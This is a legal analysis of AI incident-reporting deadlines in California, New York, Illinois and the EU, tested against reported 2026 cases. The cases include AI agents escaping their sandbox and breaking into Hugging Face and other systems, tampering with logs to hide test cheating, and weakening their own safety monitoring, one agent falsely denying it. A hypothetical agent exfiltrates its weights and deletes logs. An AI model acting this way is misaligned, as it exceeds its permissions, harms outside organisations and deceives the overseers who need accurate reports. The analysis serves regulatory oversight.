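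In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to have the state recognise international frameworks as well as federal ones (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). The enacted provision covers only federal standards, so a company that reports a theft to the AI Office under the EU Code must still report it to Cal OES if it leads to an injury.

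## New York's 72-hour deadline and the Illinois law

From 1 January 2027, frontier developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to New York, a fifth of the time California allows. The final RAISE Act covers the same four kinds of incident as California's law, so developers will not have to report a theft of model weights that hurts nobody. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the same deadline but covered many more events.

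### Two versions of the RAISE Act

The RAISE Act has two versions because New York's governor can negotiate "chapter amendments", changes to a bill that lawmakers have already passed. Governor Hochul had until the end of 2025 to act on the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that she proposed scaling it back after the technology industry lobbied against it. She signed the original on 19 December 2025, and lawmakers agreed to pass her changes the following year. She signed the changes on 27 March 2026.

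The first version required reports on "safety incidents", which a summary on the legal analysis site JD Supra describes as known or suspected cases of "critical harm" or an increased risk of it. The National Law Review lists several kinds, including the theft, accidental release or "escape" of model weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use of a model. The list closely resembles the one in SB 1047, a vetoed California bill.

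| | First version | Final version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reportable event | "Safety incident", including some events that only increase the risk of critical harm | "Critical safety incident", as in California |
| Does a theft of weights count without an injury? | Yes, if it increases the risk of critical harm | No |
| Who must report | Large developers | All frontier developers |
| Window | 72 hours | 72 hours |
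| Starting event | Discovery of the incident, or learning enough for a reasonable belief | A determination that an incident occurred, or learning enough for a reasonable belief |
| Recipient | Attorney General and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

In the earlier example, a developer discovers a theft of weights on 4 June and learns on 25 August that the thief has used the model to injure a hospital patient. New York's first version would have required a report by 7 June. The final version requires one by 28 August, and California's law requires one by 9 September. New York's final deadline is 12 days earlier than California's because its reporting window is shorter, but 82 days later than under the first version because its definition is narrower.

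The first version may have been in force for a few days. It was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after becoming law, and Hochul signed the amendment postponing that date eight days later.

### What starts the 72 hours

In the final text on the New York State Senate's website, the 72-hour deadline has two possible starting events. A developer must report within 72 hours "from a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred", or within 72 hours of "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Short descriptions of the law tend to omit these events. For example, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) gives the 72 hours without a starting event. A summary that includes only one event is also incomplete, and the omission can change the due date by weeks.

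Suppose staff notice a gap in an AI agent's activity logs on day 0. On day 2 they recover the missing entries and find that the agent deleted them to hide that it had copied its weights to an outside server. Deception like this is reportable even if it harms nobody, as long as it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company refers the case to a review committee, which determines on day 21 that it was a critical safety incident.

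| Deadline | Counted from | Report due by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York, 72 hours | Reasonable belief, day 2 | Day 5 |
| New York, 72 hours | Determination, day 21 | Day 24 |
| California, 15 days | Discovery, if good evidence is enough, day 2 | Day 17 |
| California, 15 days | Discovery, if the developer must be certain, day 21 | Day 36 |

If New York's 72 hours run from the determination, its report could be due a week after California's, despite the much shorter window. If California's 15 days are counted from day 2, New York's report is due later than California's whenever the determination comes more than 12 days after the company has grounds for a reasonable belief.

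The act does not specify which event starts the 72-hour period when both occur. Because the word "or" connects the two deadlines, a company could argue that meeting either one is enough. It could then delay its report by delaying its determination, and the reasonable-belief deadline would matter only if the company never made a determination.

The better reading is that the report is due 72 hours after whichever event comes first. This reading has a weakness too, because it makes the words about a determination almost redundant. A company that has determined an incident occurred will almost always have had grounds for a reasonable belief already. However, the act does not specify who must make the determination. If state officials concluded from a hospital's report that a model had caused an injury, their conclusion might start the developer's 72 hours even if the developer disputed the evidence.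 New York's legislature, like California's, also declared that timely reporting is essential, which favours the earlier date. A cautious company would report by day 5.

The company might still dispute that the 72 hours run from day 2. It could say that it knew then that the agent had deceived its staff, but that the committee needed 19 days to decide whether the deception showed an increased catastrophic risk. This argument is weak when an agent has secretly copied its own weights, but it would be stronger if the agent had hidden something less alarming, such as a failed test.

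Under the reasonable-belief wording, the deadline depends on what the company has learned, so executives cannot delay it by refusing to draw a conclusion from clear evidence. But the 72 hours do not start until someone at the company learns the facts. If nobody investigated the gap in the logs until day 10, the report would not be due until day 13. A large developer must describe in its framework how it identifies critical safety incidents, which gives the state some basis for challenging a company that does not look for them.

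It is also unclear whose knowledge starts the 72 hours. If an engineer understands the logs on day 2 but the company's lawyers don't hear about them until day 6, the 72 hours may already be over. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to set up internal procedures for distinguishing an ordinary bug from a critical safety incident in time to meet the New York deadline.

### Amended reports and the 24-hour warning

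A developer can meet a 72-hour deadline because the first report needs only a few basic facts. If the developer learns more later, it "may" file an amended report.

The RAISE Act requires no follow-up to the first notice. In the example, the company could send a few sentences on day 5 and never tell New York what its committee found on day 21. Signatories of the EU Code of Practice, by contrast, must send regular updates and a final report on the cause.

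Reporting is harder for developers of open-weight models, because someone else may have modified the model before the incident. In the memo accompanying her December signature, Hochul wrote that a report on such a model could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final act has no such provision, but a developer can presumably still write in its report that it doesn't know what a customer changed.

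Like California, New York requires developers to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger. The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a developer that has warned the police must still report the incident to the state within 72 hours.

Oddly, the more urgent deadline is harder to trigger. The 72 hours for filing a report can start with a reasonable belief, but the 24 hours for warning the authorities start only when the developer "discovers" the danger. Suppose a developer reasonably believes on Monday morning that its model is helping someone to injure people, and confirms the danger on Wednesday morning. It would have until Thursday morning to do both. A responsible company would warn the authorities on Monday, and the legislature could have made early warning a clear duty by using "reasonable belief"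 in both places.

### The new office and its powers

Developers will send their reports to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office within the Department of Financial Services. The department has regulated cybersecurity at financial companies for almost a decade. Spangler reports that Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, incoming deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect. Gilman is a technology lawyer who previously ran compliance at an AI security company.

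DIGIT must review every incident report from a developer, but the act sets no deadline for the review. A report that arrives within 72 hours helps little if nobody reads it for a month. The act does require large frontier developers to share the office's operating costs, which can help pay for staff.

New York gave DIGIT broad power to make rules. Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts this with California, where the agency in charge has no such general power. DIGIT can adopt the rules it needs to implement the act. It can also consider new reporting requirements, including "post-critical safety incident information", if they would help safety and transparency. It could therefore require follow-up reports and settle whether the 72 hours run from the earlier or the later starting event. It probably could not redefine a critical safety incident to bring back reports on thefts that injure nobody, since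 the definition is in the statute.

DIGIT also has more control than Cal OES over the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, because a large developer that wants a different schedule needs DIGIT's agreement. It can also pass the summaries to other government bodies.

According to EconoTimes, DIGIT opened its online registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. The filing gives officials three contacts at each company before any incident happens. DIGIT must also publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders can see who is missing. Smaller frontier developers have the same 72 hours to report an incident but do not have to register, so DIGIT might first hear of one when an incident occurs.

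Only the Attorney General can sue a company for failing to report an incident. DIGIT must consider passing incident reports to the Attorney General's office but is not required to pass them on. Attorney General Letitia James's new enforcement unit will also investigate possible harms and help develop policy, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). EconoTimes reported on 18 November that Cristy Phillips had been designated to lead the unit, which was still hiring.

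### Why New York kept 72 hours

Hochul and the bill's sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, adopted most of California's terms but kept the shorter 72-hour window. None of them appears to have publicly explained why. City & State New York reported that the negotiators bargained over the window and the event that starts it, so the choice was deliberate.

The official documents do little to explain the 72-hour deadline. Hochul complained in her memo that the original bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Copying California's definitions was a natural way to address vague duties, but a 72-hour window is already specific. The legislature's finding that timely reporting is essential does not explain the deadline either, because California's legislature made a similar finding and chose 15 days.

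New York most likely kept the 72-hour deadline because the new definition made it much less burdensome for companies. Under the first version, a developer might have had to file within 72 hours after any serious failure of its controls. Under the final version, most reports will follow an injury or a catastrophe, when a company would expect to contact the authorities quickly anyway. Keeping the deadline also left the law visibly stricter than California's, which suited its sponsors, though both explanations are inferences.

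The technology industry lobbied against the bill as a whole but seems not to have published any objection to the 72 hours in particular. Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group, welcomed the agreement on the day Hochul signed the bill, calling the alignment with California a positive step toward reducing "patchwork policy". California's trade groups complained that 15 days might be too short. That objection would be stronger against New York's 72 hours, although they do not start until the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief.

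The broader complaint is that state laws differ. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation". Wiley likewise calls the 72-hour rule a marked departure from California's law, and says New York's separate standard is in tension with the Trump administration's push for a single federal one. In December 2025, Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

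Different reporting windows are a minor part of this problem. A developer that prepares a report in 72 hours for New York can send nearly the same report to California that day, 12 days early if both windows started together. Different definitions of an incident would be more expensive, because lawyers would have to judge each event twice, but New York's amendment removed that difference.

### Illinois's 72 hours

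Illinois also sets a 72-hour deadline, but only one event can start it. Under the enacted text of SB 315, published by the Illinois General Assembly, a frontier developer must report within 72 hours of learning enough to establish a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. The text does not mention a determination, so in the example of the deleted logs, the report is due by day 5 regardless of the review committee's decision on day 21.

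The developer must send this report to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, and both must review it. Illinois's Attorney General, who can sue over a late report, therefore receives it directly, whereas New York's depends on DIGIT to pass it on. Illinois also encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving models below the 10^26 threshold.

The 24-hour warning for imminent danger works as it does in the other two states, and amending a report is again optional.

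Illinois's duty to report incidents begins when the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, because the section on incident reports has no delayed start. The published framework and the audits start on 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reports in a sentence that begins with the 2028 date, so readers could think that reporting starts then too.

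### Reporting to all three states

From January 2027, a company subject to the Illinois, New York and California laws will normally have to report to Illinois and New York first, within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe an incident has occurred. Its report to California will be due at least 12 days later. If the company discovers an imminent danger at the outset, the 24-hour warning is due before any of these reports. One call to an agency with jurisdiction over the whole incident could presumably serve as the warning under all three laws.

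New York's unclear wording matters less to a company that must also report to Illinois. Even if a court let the company wait for a determination before reporting to New York, its Illinois report would still be due by day 5, so the company would gain little by withholding the same information from New York until day 24.

The wording could still matter for a model with no connection to Illinois. New York's act requires a link to New York, so an unreleased model that runs only in California might be subject to California's 15-day deadline alone, even if it caused harm elsewhere.

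A company that reports late could be fined in several states at once, because complying with one law does not excuse it from the others. A large developer that missed all three deadlines could face fines of up to $3 million, even for first violations.

A federal standard could eventually replace the separate state deadlines, but each state has its own conditions for accepting one. New York would require the developer to send DIGIT a copy of each federal incident report at the same time as the original, so it would not lose information, as California might. Illinois would accept only a federal standard that also requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own. A federal law that covered only incident reporting could therefore meet California's and New York's conditions and still leave developers subject to Illinois's 72-hour deadline.

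## The 2026 agent break-ins tested against each deadline

In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents repeatedly acted without authorisation to enter other organisations' systems or weaken the company's own controls. This section tests the reporting deadlines against four cases: the takeover of a German wiki in the spring, a breach of an Australian Medicare portal in June, a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and two instances of weakened safety monitoring that OpenAI disclosed together on 20 October. None of these cases is publicly known to have killed or injured anyone.

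California's law and the EU's reporting duty applied throughout, but the New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts.

### From the first warnings to disclosure

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, agents running on OpenAI models broke into it during ExploitGym, an internal test of the models' hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test and tried to keep the agents off the internet. The agents were looking for a way to pass the test and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers.

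Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it on 26 August.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal service, which becomes an unauthorised message board |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time an OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
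| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to agents misusing the service during a hacking test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that the service has suffered an administrator-level compromise and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and rebuild the message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems, the computers that run its live service |
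| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unidentified AI agent |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly |

About 1,200 agents found the message board and about 700 joined the attack. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the agents had also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

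Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had informed federal authorities. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Neither The National nor KQED gives a date or names an agency that OpenAI contacted.

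Once OpenAI had made the connection to Hugging Face, it told the victim the same day and the public the next. By then, 55 days had passed since agents reached the internet on 26 May, and 23 since staff had traced the first alert to a hacking test. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the response in early July did not understand the significance of the message board. It writes in its blog post that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but the wording in the technical report from the same day is "could have". The difference would matter to a regulator trying to establish when a reporting window began.

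Outside investigators cannot settle the question either. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved. According to Mission Local, they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated the incident or fixed its causes.

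### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at Cal OES, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

The break-ins did not cause the harm that three of the act's four categories require. OpenAI lost control of its agents in the everyday sense, but loss of control and any access to model weights count only if they lead to an injury, and there was none. Nothing suggests losses large enough for the catastrophic category.

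The remaining category is deception. Arnold and Llerena (2026) tested the breach against it in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, and found it uncertain whether there was deception, whether the exception for evaluations applied and whether catastrophic risk increased.

The evidence of deception has become stronger since they wrote. They pointed out that the agents might just have used every available means to solve the task, and that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide this. OpenAI says in the technical report that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and logs so that they would not appear to have cheated, and calls these "deception attempts". Greenblatt (2026), one of the three outside investigators, describes coordinated efforts over several days to trick the test's scoring system, including attempts to tamper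 with logs. OpenAI could argue that fooling a scoring system is different from subverting its safety monitoring, but that argument is weaker for the logs, which people need in order to reconstruct what an agent did.

The evaluation exception probably does not apply. KQED reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute excludes deception only in an evaluation designed to elicit it. ExploitGym measures hacking ability, and Arnold and Llerena note that nobody appears to have designed it to produce an attack on a real company. Under KQED's reading, a developer could leave almost any deception during a test unreported.

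Catastrophic risk is the hardest requirement to meet. Arnold and Llerena argue that an incident with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. They add that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible consequences of its actions, so greater hacking skill alone proves little. However, the act lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one form of catastrophic risk, and this was such an attack. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and wrote that present capabilities make loss-of-control incidents possible. But it can still consistently say that the breach did not demonstrate a material increase in the risk of a catastrophe as large as the act describes.

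Snow's conclusion is therefore defensible, but less clear-cut than it sounded at the hearing. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings on log tampering. Cal OES has not publicly reassessed the breach in light of those findings.

An agency spokesperson later defended the law's scope, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is sensible for ordinary cybercrime. Cal OES has no special reason to hear about an AI company's stolen payroll records under a law on frontier models. But the critics were complaining about incidents like the one at Hugging Face, where the developer's own models carried out the attack.

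If the deception clause applied, and OpenAI discovered the deception on 20 July, its report was due by 4 August. It may have found the log tampering later, which would make the deadline later too. Either way, a report with only the minimum contents would have given California less information than OpenAI gave the public. It could have left out, for instance, the finding in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI's training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the breach. In the EU, that finding would belong in the root cause analysis.

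Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the breach. He has an interest in saying so, but his argument is good, because under the bill's text autonomous action and failed controls could be reportable without causing harm. The bill's 72-hour deadline, counted from 20 July, would have fallen on 23 July. If the compromise of the internal service on 5 July was already reportable, the report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems.

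### Why the EU result might not repeat

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the AI Act made the breach reportable but may not require reports of future incidents.

The first half of this argument is easiest to support under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed. Its five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. A large intrusion into another company's live systems fits that description well. If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, its first report was due by 25 July. The public does not know when OpenAI informed the AI Office or whether it used the formal reporting procedure.

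The Act alone is less clear because its definition of a serious incident does not list cyberattacks. The Commission would have to show serious harm to property or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, perhaps through the customer datasets. DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in this definition are undefined or vague.

OpenAI's first report may have been due earlier. On 27 June, staff linked agents to misuse of the internal service, and on 5 July they found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. If that was itself a serious cybersecurity breach, the report was due by 10 July, a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI could argue that a compromise confined to one of its own services was not serious enough to count.

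Even a report on 10 July would probably not have prevented the attack. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents would target Hugging Face, and the Commission had no power to order corrective measures until August. The AI Office could have asked why the tests had resumed, which might have led OpenAI to look again at the message board.

It is uncertain whether the EU AI Act would cover future incidents, mainly because that depends on which models are involved. A highly capable model that OpenAI kept in-house carried out most of the attack. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol repeated part of the intrusion and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-5.6 in June, so if it was available in the EU, the Act clearly covered one of the models involved. Without GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report, because the in-house model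 had never reached the market and the Act exempts research before market placement.

OpenAI's description of the stronger model also changed. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called it a "pre-release model". A week later, the company added that it was an internal research prototype never intended for release. The correction may be accurate, but it matters legally because the Commission's guidelines refer to models that a company intends to place on the market.

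Andrš warns that companies cannot safely rely on this distinction, but the law remains unsettled. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts question how far the EU's powers extend to incidents during testing, although the EU says its existing rules give regulators the tools they need. Such incidents are not limited to OpenAI's models. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

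A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office knew of a separate incident called "RubyGems" and was in contact with OpenAI about it, but had received no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. The missing report therefore does not prove a violation without a finding that the incident was severe enough to require one.

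### New York's text applied to July

If New York's final RAISE Act had been in force, it would probably have led to the same result as California's law, because their definitions match. OpenAI would have had to report only if the agents' deception demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk.

If it did, the 72 hours would have run from when OpenAI knew enough to form a reasonable belief. Counting from 20 July, the report would have been due by 23 July, 12 days before California's date. OpenAI's public statement of 21 July contained most of what New York requires in a first report, so the company could have met this deadline with little extra work. It would still have had to file with the state, since a blog post does not satisfy the duty.

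The act's second starting event, a "determination" that an incident has occurred, could have produced a much later deadline. On 28 July, OpenAI said that its safety committees would consider the incident after the company had completed its review. If a committee had classified the breach as a critical safety incident on 26 August, the day OpenAI published the technical report, counting from that determination would have moved the deadline to 29 August, 25 days after California's. Under the better reading, the deadline would still have been 23 July, as it would have been under Illinois's law, which has no determination option.

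The act also requires a link to New York. GPT-5.6 Sol would easily meet this requirement if New Yorkers could use the model, but the in-house model would fall outside the act if OpenAI had developed and run it entirely outside New York. As in the EU, whether the law applied could therefore depend on the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, the less dangerous model.

The first version of the act defined a safety incident more broadly, so it might have required a report much earlier. If the compromise on 5 July was a critical failure of technical controls that increased the risk of critical harm, OpenAI's 72 hours would have ended on 8 July. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

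### The German wiki

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts over two months. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Reuters had found that the company's leaders knew about it weeks before saying anything publicly.

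OpenAI filed a report with the European Commission, but the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not say when, so nobody outside OpenAI and the Commission can tell whether it was on time. OpenAI must have known of the incident by 5 September, so if the five-day deadline applied, it passed no later than 10 September. If OpenAI's leaders learned of the incident in mid-August, that deadline would have passed in August.

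OpenAI also may not have had to report the incident at all. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so the incident does not clearly meet the Act's definition. The takeover might count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code if the agents got around security controls, but the case is weaker if they only posted on a neglected site that anyone could edit. OpenAI may have reported to the AI Office as a precaution, so its report does not show that another company would have to file one.

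SB 53 did not cover the wiki incident either, according to Mission Local. Nobody was hurt, and posting messages on a website is not deception in itself, even if the developer doesn't know about it. If the agents had disguised the posts to hide them from OpenAI, the deception clause might apply, but OpenAI would still have to find that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. The final text of New York's RAISE Act would lead to the same result.

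The length of the reporting window made little difference here, because outsiders found the activity before OpenAI did. TNW points out that a system relying on the provider to notice incidents fails when the provider misses one. The Code's duty to search media reports and research for signs of incidents could help, but only after someone else has discovered the incident.

### The Australian Medicare portal

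In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

The date OpenAI discovered the breach is unknown. If it found out in June, it waited at least two months to tell the government, but if it found the breach in September while going through old logs, it may have done so within days. OpenAI was reviewing past activity at the time. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the company had sent notices to 100 outside organisations by 30 September. The notices covered cases in which a model had bypassed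 security controls, might have made an online service less available, or had otherwise harmed a website or service.

The EU definition of a serious incident does not generally require the harm to occur in Europe, so the breach could be reportable to the AI Office. The Code's five-day deadline could apply because an agent entered a government health portal, though the breach might not count as serious if its effects were minor. If the deadline did apply, OpenAI's first report would have been due by 5 October at the latest, since the company knew about the breach by some date in September. No report to the AI Office is publicly known.

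Neither California nor New York would require a report on the known facts, which include no injury and no deception of OpenAI. Even if the incident had been reportable in either state, OpenAI would have had to tell state officials, not the Australian government. The deadlines prioritize notifying officials over notifying victims, who may be in the best position to limit the damage.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

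The cases that OpenAI described on 20 October fit California's deception clause better than the break-ins do. In two recent instances, agents interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied having done it (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

The agent that made no false denial is unlikely to have triggered the clause, because an agent can weaken monitoring without deceiving anyone, for example by openly changing a setting after misunderstanding an instruction. The other agent deceived its developer about the subject the clause covers. OpenAI could argue that the lie did not subvert the monitoring because the agent had already weakened it. But a false denial can delay the repair, which is a good reason to treat the two acts together.

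The evaluation exception would not apply if the agents were doing ordinary work, as the reference to routine instructions suggests. Catastrophic risk is again the hardest element to assess. OpenAI said that the behaviour might be "benign" persistence but acknowledged that it had no satisfying explanation. A developer that cannot explain why its agent disabled monitoring is poorly placed to rule out a greater risk, but it could also argue that an unexplained event does not "demonstrate" one.

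Arnold and Llerena's general criticism of the clause is persuasive here. The clause requires a report only after the developer has established whether an event was deceptive or shows greater risk, which may take a long investigation. But reports are meant to inform officials about events that nobody fully understands.

If the false denial was a critical safety incident, OpenAI's report to California was due no later than 4 November, 15 days after the public disclosure. New York's 72 hours would have ended by 23 October. Both deadlines would be earlier if OpenAI understood the case before publishing. The EU would probably not require a report, because the known facts include neither a harm listed in Article 3(49) nor an obvious cybersecurity breach. This is the only one of the four cases where the American definition may cover more than the European one.

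### Latest reporting dates for the four cases

The table uses the better reading of each deadline. If the date OpenAI learned of an incident isn't public, the table gives the latest date consistent with OpenAI's public statements or notices.

| Incident | When OpenAI knew | EU Code of Practice | California | New York, as if in force | Actual report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face breach | 20 July; warning signs from late May | 25 July; 10 July if the internal compromise counted | None, according to Cal OES; 4 August if the deception clause applied | Probably none; 23 July if the deception clause applied | Hugging Face told on 20 July, public on 21 July; AI Office told, date unknown |
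| German wiki | Unknown, but weeks before 5 September | 10 September at the latest, if a serious breach | None | None | Report to the Commission, date undisclosed |
| Australian Medicare portal | Unknown, but by September | 5 October at the latest, if a serious breach | None on the known facts | None on the known facts | Australian government told in September; any report to the AI Office unknown |
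| Weakened safety monitoring | Unknown, but by 20 October | Probably none | 4 November at the latest, if the deception clause applied | 23 October at the latest, if the deception clause applied | Public on 20 October; any report to Cal OES unknown |

The unknowns in the last column have different causes. Cal OES keeps incident reports confidential, so OpenAI could have reported the false denial without the public knowing. The Commission has confirmed that a report on the wiki exists and has withheld only its date.

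### Subpoenas, a lawsuit and questions from Brussels

State attorneys general acted without waiting for an incident report. On 3 August, 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Three weeks later, Alabama announced a subpoena, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

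California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, alleging that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments inadequately and misled the public about its safety practices.

According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. Few of these incidents may have been reportable under SB 53, so the difference does not mean that OpenAI broke the law more than 50 times. The figures suggest that a company could have dozens of such incidents without having to report any of them to California.

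The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to provide details about the "full universe of incidents" it knew of (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If this is true, a subpoena did not get officials the full record that a broader reporting duty might have. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Google's disclosure supports the point about the industry, but it does not address the allegation that OpenAI withheld information.

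The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of California's unfair competition law. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum SB 53 fine for one violation, though a court could count violations very differently. The state is also asking for orders that would require OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the alleged danger to the public, which could matter more than the penalties. It also wants restitution and any profits from the violations.

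Regnier said in September that the Commission remained in close contact with OpenAI about the wiki incident, and that incident reports had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by 24 November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

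## Where the 72-hour and 15-day windows came from

The EU adopted a 72-hour deadline for reporting personal data breaches in 2016, and American drug-trial rules give companies 15 days to report serious, unexpected reactions. The AI laws reuse these numbers, but the deadlines often run from different events, and the American AI laws require less after the report.

### Five older sets of deadlines

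The oldest of the European models is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). NIS2, the European Union's 2022 directive on the cybersecurity of essential and important services, combines a 72-hour report with an earlier warning and a later final report. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets tighter limits for banks and other financial firms under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA).

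Title 6 of the U.S. Code, *Domestic Security*, contains the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). *IND safety reporting*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers trials of investigational new drugs.

| Rule | What the organisation reports | Window | Starting event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights at risk | 72 hours, where feasible | Becoming aware of the breach |
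| NIS2 | Early warning of a significant incident | 24 hours | Becoming aware of the incident |
| NIS2 | Fuller notification | 72 hours | Becoming aware of the incident |
| NIS2 | Final report | One month | Submitting the notification |
| DORA | First notice of a major IT incident | 4 hours, and normally no more than 24 hours after becoming aware | Classifying the incident as major |
| DORA | Intermediate report | 72 hours | Submitting the first notice |
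| DORA | Final report | One month | Submitting the latest intermediate report |
| CIRCIA | Cyber incident | 72 hours | Reasonably believing that it occurred |
| CIRCIA | Ransom payment | 24 hours | Making the payment |
| Drug trials | Serious and unexpected suspected reaction | 15 calendar days | Determining that it qualifies |
| Drug trials | Unexpected fatal or life-threatening suspected reaction | 7 calendar days | First receiving the information |

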